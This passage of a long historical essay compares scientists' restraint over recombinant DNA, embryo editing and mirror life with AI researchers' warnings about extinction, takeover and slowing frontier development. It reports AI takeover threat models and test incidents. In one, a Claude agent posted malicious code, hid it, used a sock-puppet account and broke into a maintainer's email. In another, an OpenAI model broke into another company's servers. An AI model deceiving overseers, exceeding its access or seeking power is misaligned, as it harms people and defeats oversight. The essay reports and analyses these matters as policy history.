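The more serious complaint is that the agenda left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg answered that those possibilities were far in the future, while laboratories were already planning the experiments that worried the organisers. The meeting had only three and a half days to discuss those experiments, and a debate about human nature would probably have produced no rules. This is a good defence for leaving out human genetics but a weaker one for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet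 Union was by then secretly setting up a large programme to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare. Five Soviet scientists attended, and one told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The biologists followed the physicists' example but left out weapons, the subject that had troubled the physicists most, although discussing them at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme.

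### Why the pause held

Time compared the Berg letter with Leo Szilard's failed appeal for secrecy in 1939. The small size of their community only partly explains why the biologists succeeded, since Szilard had failed even though just two laboratories mattered in 1939. His request had seemed to come from a couple of refugees, while the 1974 request came from the leaders of the field. It also had the endorsement of the Academy, whose president had insisted that it not look like a private letter to colleagues. Scientists also had to ask one another for plasmids, and Berg learned from some of these requests that others were planning the kind of experiment he had given up.

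The absence of war mattered more. Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany, so German physicists could not be part of the agreement, and the others had to worry about what Germany was doing. Berg could invite everyone, because the danger he described threatened all countries and the first victims would probably have been laboratory staff. War can also encourage secrecy. American physicists agreed to hold back papers in 1940 partly because France was falling, but they were trying to get ahead of an enemy and did not want to stop the research itself.

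Public funders could also make the request binding. In the summer of 1974, before Asilomar, the French research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews. Nobody had that power over Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which hoped that publishing first would help it raise money. The biologists, unlike the physicists, also knew roughly when their pause would end. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and led to a meeting where they could argue for resuming work. A young researcher could accept this more easily than secrecy of unknown length.

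Berg himself doubted that the method would work for later disputes, because they involved more money and deeper moral disagreements.

### Editing human embryos

In 2012 scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for changing DNA in living cells. The tool made it practical to alter a human embryo, and any child born from that embryo could pass the change to later generations. Early in 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, joined other biologists in urging colleagues not to try this in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, McElheny (2015), who had covered Asilomar as a reporter, drew a different lesson from its stormy aftermath, that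 people should not let irrationality derail the new debate.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Investigators in China found that he had raised his own money and evaded supervision, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. One person could break the restraint because funders could not stop someone who did not need their grants. The summit had also set no date for deciding what to allow. In 2019 Berg was among the scientists and ethicists who asked governments to forbid births from edited embryos for a fixed period.

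Geoff Mulgan, who was head of policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, uses this case in his book *When Science Meets Power*. *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he doubts researchers should be left to regulate their own fields, "any more than the military can be put in charge of wars". He argues that serious discussion of regulation usually starts after a technology has spread around the world, and concludes that governments, rather than researchers, should do the regulating.

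Asilomar gives Mulgan some support, since the scientists' agreement had force because a government agency adopted it. But no agency had noticed the danger before the scientists pointed it out. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos before 2018, but its officials enforced them only after the births. Governments are also sometimes less cautious than scientists, as when the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb against scientific advice. Mulgan concedes that politicians struggle to govern something so complex. Scientists can therefore reasonably claim the right to raise an alarm and pause their own work while others decide, but they have a much weaker claim to decide alone when the pause should end.

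### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the opposite form. Mirror life would consist of organisms made entirely of such reversed molecules.

Enzymes bind other molecules by shape, so those that break down an ordinary protein usually cannot break down its mirror image. Mirror proteins might therefore make long-lasting drugs. But antibodies, antibiotics and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might fail against a mirror bacterium for the same reason. A mirror bacterium also could not digest much of the world's food, which might slow it down, although some nutrients have no handedness.

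*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria were among their favourites. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the foundation gave three million dollars that year for work towards mirror cells. Two of the recipients, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, later changed their minds about the work.

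On 12 December 2024 they and 36 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless there is compelling evidence that the danger is not real. According to the American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025), they asked funders not to support such work and asked scientists to pause it.

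At least one laboratory had already stopped. Common Dreams reports that Adamala, who had been trying to build a mirror cell, "changed track" in 2023. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be trying to make a mirror organism. This is real restraint, but nobody has had to give up a result that was nearly within reach, because experts think mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away.

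Conditions otherwise resemble those of 1974, in that the field is small and depends heavily on public grants. Scientists at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 broadly agreed that the risks of mirror bacteria outweighed the benefits and that regulation was necessary, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. But this pause has no obvious end. Biologists in the 1970s could test weakened bacteria and relax the rules step by step. Biologists today can safely study the separate molecules of mirror life, but the only full test would be to make the organism.

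Biologists also have to decide how far short of a living mirror cell to stop. Late in 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts set up to deal with the problem, warned that other research might make mirror life possible by accident. Some biologists are making mirror molecules for medicine, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Somebody could combine their results to make mirror life, even if neither group wants it. The United Nations' scientific advisory board has pointed out that laboratories already have enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

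*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026) describes a debate for diplomats in which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. The policy discussion was still at an early stage in November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) explained the basic science to officials so that they could start from the same facts. A funder can easily refuse to pay for a mirror bacterium, but will find it much harder to decide which drug project or artificial cell brings one too close to being made.

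## Since 2015: AI researchers who warn about their own work

In January 2017 a group of AI researchers met at Asilomar, where Berg and his colleagues had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that now helps pay for the *Bulletin*'s reporting on AI, hosted the meeting.

The institute had published an open letter two years before, after a similar meeting in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The letter was hardly a warning, since the signatories asked for research on making AI dependable and beneficial and mentioned pitfalls mostly in passing. That month Musk gave ten million dollars for such research.

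In 2017 the participants at Asilomar agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. They agreed, for example, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that systems able to improve themselves need strict controls, and that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or company. The biologists of 1975 had matched particular precautions to particular experiments, and a government agency that funded the work adopted their rules the next day. The 2017 principles were not tied to specific experiments, and no funder was prepared to enforce them, so a company could endorse all 23 without changing anything it did. However, nobody in 2017 had a system dangerous enough to need such detailed precautions.

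AI researchers also began to read about the physicists. The Information, a technology publication, reports that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) has become essential reading at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and is a favourite of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's employees are reading it while they build a technology they worry about. The book became even more popular after a widely read 2024 essay predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. Readers can draw very different lessons from it, including that a brilliant team should build the weapon first. Some think Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb suits their situation better, because it describes two rival powers racing to build the same weapon while secrets leak between them.

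### Hinton and "technically sweet" work

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. The work won him a Nobel Prize, and nearly all of today's AI depends on it. When people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By 2023, when he described this answer to the *New York Times*, he had stopped giving it.

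Oppenheimer made the remark at his 1954 security hearing, while explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once Teller and Ulam found a design that worked. Hinton's version left out the rest of the sentence, in which Oppenheimer said that people argue about what to do with a discovery only after they have had their technical success. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos gave him much the same reason for staying. Oppenheimer was describing how physicists behave, and probably did not mean the remark as a defence.

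Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought AI as capable as a person was decades away, but now thought it was closer. According to Fortune (2026), he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. Unlike Rotblat, who had withheld his work, Hinton gave up his job in order to warn; he was 75, and other people were carrying on the research.

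His warnings have become more frequent and more specific. In September 2026 he spoke at a briefing for senators at the US Capitol. That month, Ma (2026) reported his account of how AI could turn on people without any human villain in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A system with a goal works out subgoals, or steps toward that goal, and getting rid of people might be one of them. He said the system's main concern is whatever goal somebody has given it, not human well-being.

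In October Hinton replied to Jensen Huang, who built Nvidia into the leading maker of AI chips and had attacked his predictions. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, adds that Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed a similar body for atomic energy. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* takes its title from a bleak remark of Hinton's. Einstein, whose role was limited to signing a letter to Roosevelt, came to feel something similar about it.

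### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Russell, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of the three leading AI companies, also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

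The atomic scientists never had a list of signatories like that. The closest equivalent in 1945 would have been a Franck Report signed by General Groves. But the signatories could agree on the sentence because it committed them to so little. It gave no probability, date or remedy, whereas the Franck Report had set out a forecast, a mechanism and a proposal, all of which others could attack. The press release said the coalition was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, but the signatures showed only that many well-informed people believed it was.

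The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the release that AI researchers needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". He probably meant conversations about preventing harm, and there were some. Szilard asked his colleagues for secrecy, and the theorists at Berkeley worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But many of the most consequential conversations before the bomb were about how to get governments to build it, and the scientists who dissented in 1945 did so in secret. The public debate that people usually admire began after Hiroshima. If AI researchers are holding theirs in advance, they are doing better than the nuclear scientists did.

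He also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It did so through the test ban and the 1972 treaties, which came 18 to 27 years after the first bomb. But the campaign for international control failed, and it is the part of this history that most resembles an early warning from scientists.

### Hansen's three lessons

In July 2023, the month the film *Oppenheimer* opened, University of Chicago political scientist John Mark Hansen made the fullest case for copying the atomic scientists. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, he argued that people who make revolutionary advances have both the expertise and the moral duty to help society deal with the dangers. He drew three lessons from the Met Lab.

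His first is that nobody can take back scientific knowledge once it exists, so scientists must tell their leaders about it. His example is the letter that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed in 1939, which he calls the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility. The example is awkward because Szilard had spent that spring trying to stop knowledge from spreading, and he kept trying in 1940, with some success. The letter also asked the government to move towards a bomb, so an AI researcher who followed it exactly would tell the president to build superintelligence before China does.

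Hansen's second lesson is that discovery may be irreversible but people can still regulate its effects. He credits the scientists with test bans, agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, and arms control, and thinks the system they fostered helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war after 1945. The scientists did contribute to all three, though governments usually acted when they had reasons of their own. The system's effect is harder to assess, because fear of retaliation and luck would also explain why there have been no further nuclear attacks.

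The third lesson is that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology through a transparent democratic process. The Met Lab scientists are good models here because they fought the army for this and partly won it in the McMahon Act. But civilian control did not produce openness. The act carried the death penalty for some disclosures, and an elected president decided to build the hydrogen bomb after a meeting of a few minutes.

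Hansen applies the third lesson to companies as well as armies. He argues that private ownership of ideas keeps knowledge from spreading, as military secrecy once did, and that executives now make choices that belong to the public. This is his strongest point about AI. The scientists of 1945 could at least lobby for a law about who would run a government programme, whereas today's researchers work for firms whose plans no voter has approved.

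He also recounts that James Franck, as a young man in the First World War, was an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. His friend Niels Bohr criticised him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply. This helps to explain why Franck would not join the Met Lab until Compton promised him a hearing on how America used the bomb.

### Christiano in Toronto

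Paul Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures over three evenings in Toronto that November. He used to lead research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model to raise its predicted ratings. The method made chatbots far more useful, but it trains a model to do whatever earns high ratings, which can include fooling the raters.

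Christiano, like the founders of the *Bulletin*, was warning about something he had helped to make. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person fighting the US military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can.

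He gave two other figures that month. One is in the title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports the other, a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This second figure covers only whether AI could take over, not whether it would. If both rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30 per cent chance that a system with that power would use it. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent over three, and the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two is about 44 per cent. That fits his remark that much of the risk is further out.

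Christiano had a kind of evidence that Szilard lacked in 1939. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes an incident from a test of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Asked to solve a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When human maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done, created a second account that posed as an ordinary user to back its request, and broke into a maintainer's email. The incident shows that a current system can deceive people to finish a task, but concluding that a future one would try to seize power takes a further argument about how such habits grow with ability.

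In his second lecture he explained why a government might struggle to respond. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes his view that a hostile system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person would not know whether the trouble came from AI, a technology company or a government abusing its powers.

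Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. He also wanted the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it, and the company would then not dare to slow down even if its models were going wrong. In one month he was warning the public, asking others to hold back and trying to influence the work from inside. Szilard had combined his methods in much the same way in 1939 and 1940.

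On 4 December, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) drew a hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Posner (2026) had made the same comparison in August in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, but he described physicists who knew the dangers better than anyone and felt powerless to impose limits. Each account is partly right. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant had enormous influence when they told governments that a bomb was possible, but Franck and Szilard had very little when they asked a government not to use one.

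### A second clock

In September 2024 IMD, a business school in Switzerland, started the AI Safety Clock, acknowledging the Doomsday Clock as its inspiration (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could do humanity significant harm. IMD first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight and had moved it to 24 before making its largest single move, to 20, a year after the launch. In March 2026 it moved the clock to 18.

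Michael Wade, the professor behind IMD's clock, wrote in TIME that at 29 minutes the world was about halfway to midnight. That implies a one-hour scale, on which the world has now gone 70 per cent of the way. The *Bulletin* does not use such a scale for its clock. The hand of IMD's clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months. At that rate it would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028, though nobody at IMD has made that forecast.

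Wade's team scores AI on three qualities: sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (what it can do in the physical world). The team also counts regulation, which could move the hand back. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts who add their judgement to the results. IMD says this is more rigorous than the personal guesses of famous people. But IMD gives no rule for turning news into minutes, so readers can't check the clock's moves any better than they can check those of the original Clock.

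The new clock's hand stands for a single danger, which answers one complaint about the old clock. In explaining the March move, IMD (2026) cited models released in quick succession, AI in weapons and weaker American regulation, which clearly bear on control. It also cited job cuts at Amazon and sales of humanoid robots, whose relevance is less clear. Like the *Bulletin*'s staff, Wade insists that his clock is not alarmist. But he could not copy the authority of the *Bulletin*'s founders, who had built the weapon they were warning about.

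Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the original Clock, has moved closer to the AI researchers' views. The board's January 2026 statement had not discussed AI escaping human control. In September, he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. When an interviewer mentioned estimates of a 10 per cent chance of extinction, he was glad that the world could at last start discussing such risks.

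### Are the warnings advertising?

On the day the 2023 statement appeared, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", like someone who wants to look dangerous without having to fight. PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes him and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement self-serving hype. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and a company that asks for regulation may hope to help write it.

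This suspicion is reasonable in the case of the company heads, who signed and went on building. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a value above two trillion dollars, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that its investors can't complain that Amodei didn't warn them. The warnings may still be sincere, but they did not drive investors away, so the company lost little by issuing them.

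It is much harder to say this of people who left. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that executives softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Rushkoff conceded in 2023 that most of the signatories meant well.

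The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler version of the charge, in which the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose creations ordinary people can't understand, and that those men have come to believe it themselves.

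This explains well why people readily listen to frightening claims from Silicon Valley. It doesn't show whether those claims are true, since a belief with a suspicious origin may still be correct. The better answer to Ball is evidence from outside the industry, such as the test Christiano described, which came from a British government institute. The problem also isn't unique to AI, since Benjamin Wilson raised it about Hans Bethe's consulting work.

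### Present harms and conflicting experts

Baker also objected that talk of extinction distracts regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", such as exploited labour, stolen data and the energy that computing consumes. In September, Lennard (2026) repeated the objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* and added AI weapons to the list. Hendrycks had replied in 2023 that looking only at present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

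The dispute depends on whether the two concerns compete for attention or help each other, which nobody has measured for AI. The campaign against nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. Fallout was a present harm, and public anger about it helped produce a treaty that people also wanted for larger reasons. The campaign worked because the treaty served both purposes. Independent inspection of AI companies might also serve both, but a law about data centres' electricity would do little to stop an AI takeover.

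Experts also disagree widely about the danger. The full title of *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (Bremmer, 2026) adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when. The first four estimates below are from IMD's collection.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 20–30% | Existential catastrophe | – |
| Dario Amodei | 10–15% | Catastrophe for civilisation | – |
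| Yoshua Bengio | 10% | Catastrophe for civilisation | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Human extinction, without strict regulation | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, at full speed of development | 3 years |

These people are not all answering the same question, and none of them calculated their answer. Hinton's view has also changed. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", although it gives at least as high a risk as his own earlier estimate over a third of the time. Huang also has reason to bring up Hinton's record. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, but five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists.

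The atomic scientists' forecasts give some idea of how far to trust predictions from people building a new technology. Franck's group was right about how soon a rival bomb would come, but Eugene Wigner was badly wrong about Germany's progress. The physicists were good at judging what was physically possible but poor at judging what a hidden rival was doing. By that standard, AI researchers deserve a serious hearing on what their systems can do, but less deference on how governments and rivals will respond. Any precise estimate of the chance of extinction depends on both kinds of judgment. Researchers who warn of extinction can fairly reply that nobody needs a precise figure, because a chance of 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, would be far too high.

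### What followed from the warnings

The early letters led to research funding and a nonbinding endorsement. Musk's donation paid for research projects in 2015, and in 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles.

Much more happened after the 2023 statement, but how much the statement contributed is uncertain. Within six months Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the American institute. But ChatGPT had startled governments months before the statement appeared, and Vice President Kamala Harris had already called the heads of the AI companies to a meeting. The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause did not lead to one. Some of the gains were also reversed when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's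 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

The clearest effects came in September 2026. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill. Their support is far from enough to pass a law, but it is directly linked to the warning. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to keep outside evaluators permanently at Anthropic to inspect its work, and Altman soon followed.

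Fortune observes that neither Hinton's departure nor that of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had an effect on this scale, though both were far more eminent than Coxon. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Audrey Tang (2026), who signed the 2023 statement, attributes the difference to researchers still inside the companies, who backed Coxon at once. Tang also points to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model under test broke into another company's servers, and to a letter that month from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies. Ball suggests that Coxon was the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI. These other factors make it difficult to say how much effect the resignation itself had. The order of events was the reverse at the *Bulletin*, where unknown laboratory scientists began the work and famous names came later.

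In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argued that the chance of a rational decision falls to zero once everybody is talking about a subject, and he saw the sudden agreement to slow down as a bad sign. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, had the opposite worry, that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Harold Urey's readers had the same problem in 1946, because the remedy depended on Stalin. Americans frightened by AI are better placed in one respect, because several of the leading companies are in the United States, where their own government can regulate them.

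## Since 2023: whether AI developers can hold back

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Chicago physicists of 1945 could not have published such an appeal, though it is strange that the signatories were asking for help to slow work they were doing themselves.

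### What has changed since Los Alamos

The US government owned the Manhattan Project's laboratories, plants and bombs. Oppenheimer could advise the government, but he could not have postponed the first test because he had doubts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic needed no official's permission to delay training his company's next model, a delay he announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That is a real gain in power for the people who build the technology, but only a few executives have it. A junior researcher at an AI company has about as much formal say over its plans as a young chemist had at the Met Lab.

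AI developers are also funded differently from the Manhattan Project, which had a single customer that paid about two billion dollars and did not expect a profit. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In September, Karpf (2026) had remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale. He concluded that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. Investors may be more tolerant than he assumes, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay asks little of shareholders.

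The freedom to speak has grown the most. The army let Joseph Rotblat leave Los Alamos on condition that he hide his reasons. The Anthropic employees who warned about their own work in September 2026 did so in public, and some of them kept their jobs. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) responded to these public warnings with dismay. AI researchers who speak out mostly risk losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

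AI companies also find it harder than General Groves did to replace people who leave. By the summer of 1945 the Chicago scientists had done most of their work, whereas AI companies still compete fiercely for experienced researchers. Employees used this bargaining power most dramatically in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. They had enough power to overturn the board's decision, but they did not use it to slow the development of AI.

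Leaving can even speed up the race. Rotblat went into medical physics, but Amodei and several colleagues who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded a competitor in 2021. Researchers' bargaining power may not last, either, because a company loses less when a researcher leaves if AI is doing more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to ABC News, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

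### "It was possible to find them"

AI researchers who could leave or object mostly keep working. Tallarita (2026) looked for an explanation in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and found several reasons that sounded "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now (*Why would anyone build it?*).

One argument against holding back is that nobody can stop a discovery. Oppenheimer said that scientists find deep things not because they are useful but "because it was possible to find them". James Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to build a bomb, and began taking sleeping pills, which he told an interviewer 28 years later he had taken every night since. By 1943 he was leading the British team on the Manhattan Project.

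This argument is a good one for facts of nature. Once fission was known, several physicists quickly thought of a chain reaction, so anyone who kept quiet would have lost the credit and delayed the idea very little. But a frontier model is an enormous industrial product, and only a few companies have the computing power to make one. They can choose when to train it and how carefully. Even if someone is certain to build superintelligence eventually, a few more years could greatly help people who don't yet know how to control it.

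Tallarita also notes that if the technology is coming anyway, there is no point in his asking whether to build it. Anyone who relies on this claim of inevitability should worry that it would excuse work on any technology. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises AI leaders for combining it with the claim that only they can keep people safe from what they create. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if builders' decisions can make AI safe or dangerous, builders can also decide how fast to develop it. Amodei largely agrees, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

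Newport disputes inevitability for a different reason. He thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and he dismisses the idea of AI improving itself as 1960s science fiction. That dismissal is hard to accept given METR's finding that AI already accounts for much of the acceleration at one of the leading companies, though the finding doesn't show how far the process can go.

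### "A rival will do it"

Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to begin work on a bomb because they feared Germany might build one, but they had to guess what Germany was doing. AI developers can see that they are in a race, because their rivals sell products that anyone can test. So they can more easily follow Haydn Belfield's advice to check that a race exists before joining it.

The race among AI developers is also close. According to Amodei's figures, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year on its own would therefore probably fall behind several American competitors and might fall behind a Chinese one too. Anthropic has made this argument itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier*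 (Downes, 2026) repeats a news site's quotation of the company, which said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

The same figures give less support to the case against a shared slowdown. Anthropic's nearest rivals are in the United States rather than China, under the same government, and their leaders say they are willing to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that when Amodei asked the industry on 12 September to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. If the American companies slowed down together, they could give up some of their lead over China without losing all of it.

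The American lead might last longer than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, and can also steal American methods. Slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. The Soviet bomb programme also saved time by stealing, but the Soviet Union could have finished without help, and presumably China could too. On this reasoning, a shared American slowdown could last for months, but probably not for years.

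Tallarita found a related motive in Rhodes's account of the decades after 1945, when nuclear weapons became a sign of national status. Governments without them resented being told that only other countries needed them for security. A government that saw superintelligence as a similar sign of status might want its own even if nobody threatened it.

### "Better that careful people lead"

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and makes its competitors copy them. He does not say that Anthropic must build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

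This is a better argument than the one most of the atomic scientists had for staying. Franck joined the Met Lab because he was promised a hearing, but the government ignored what he said. A competitor that is losing recruits, by contrast, has a reason to change. Amodei admits, however, that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that taking the lead makes every other company move faster.

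One reader of StanislavKrym's post put the case for careful leaders into numbers. Suppose that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first, and 60 per cent if anybody else does. Dropping out then looks like a bad bet. But the sum leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on the others. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of coming first, and *r* is the chance that things go well when a rival wins the tighter race, then

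chance of a good outcome = ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × *r*

which is more than 60 per cent only if *r* is more than 50 per cent. If competition from Anthropic makes its rivals hurry so much that their chance of success drops by over ten points, the world would be safer without the company. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so the argument cannot justify very much confidence in either direction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same objection without the arithmetic. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to do both, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the effect is weaker.

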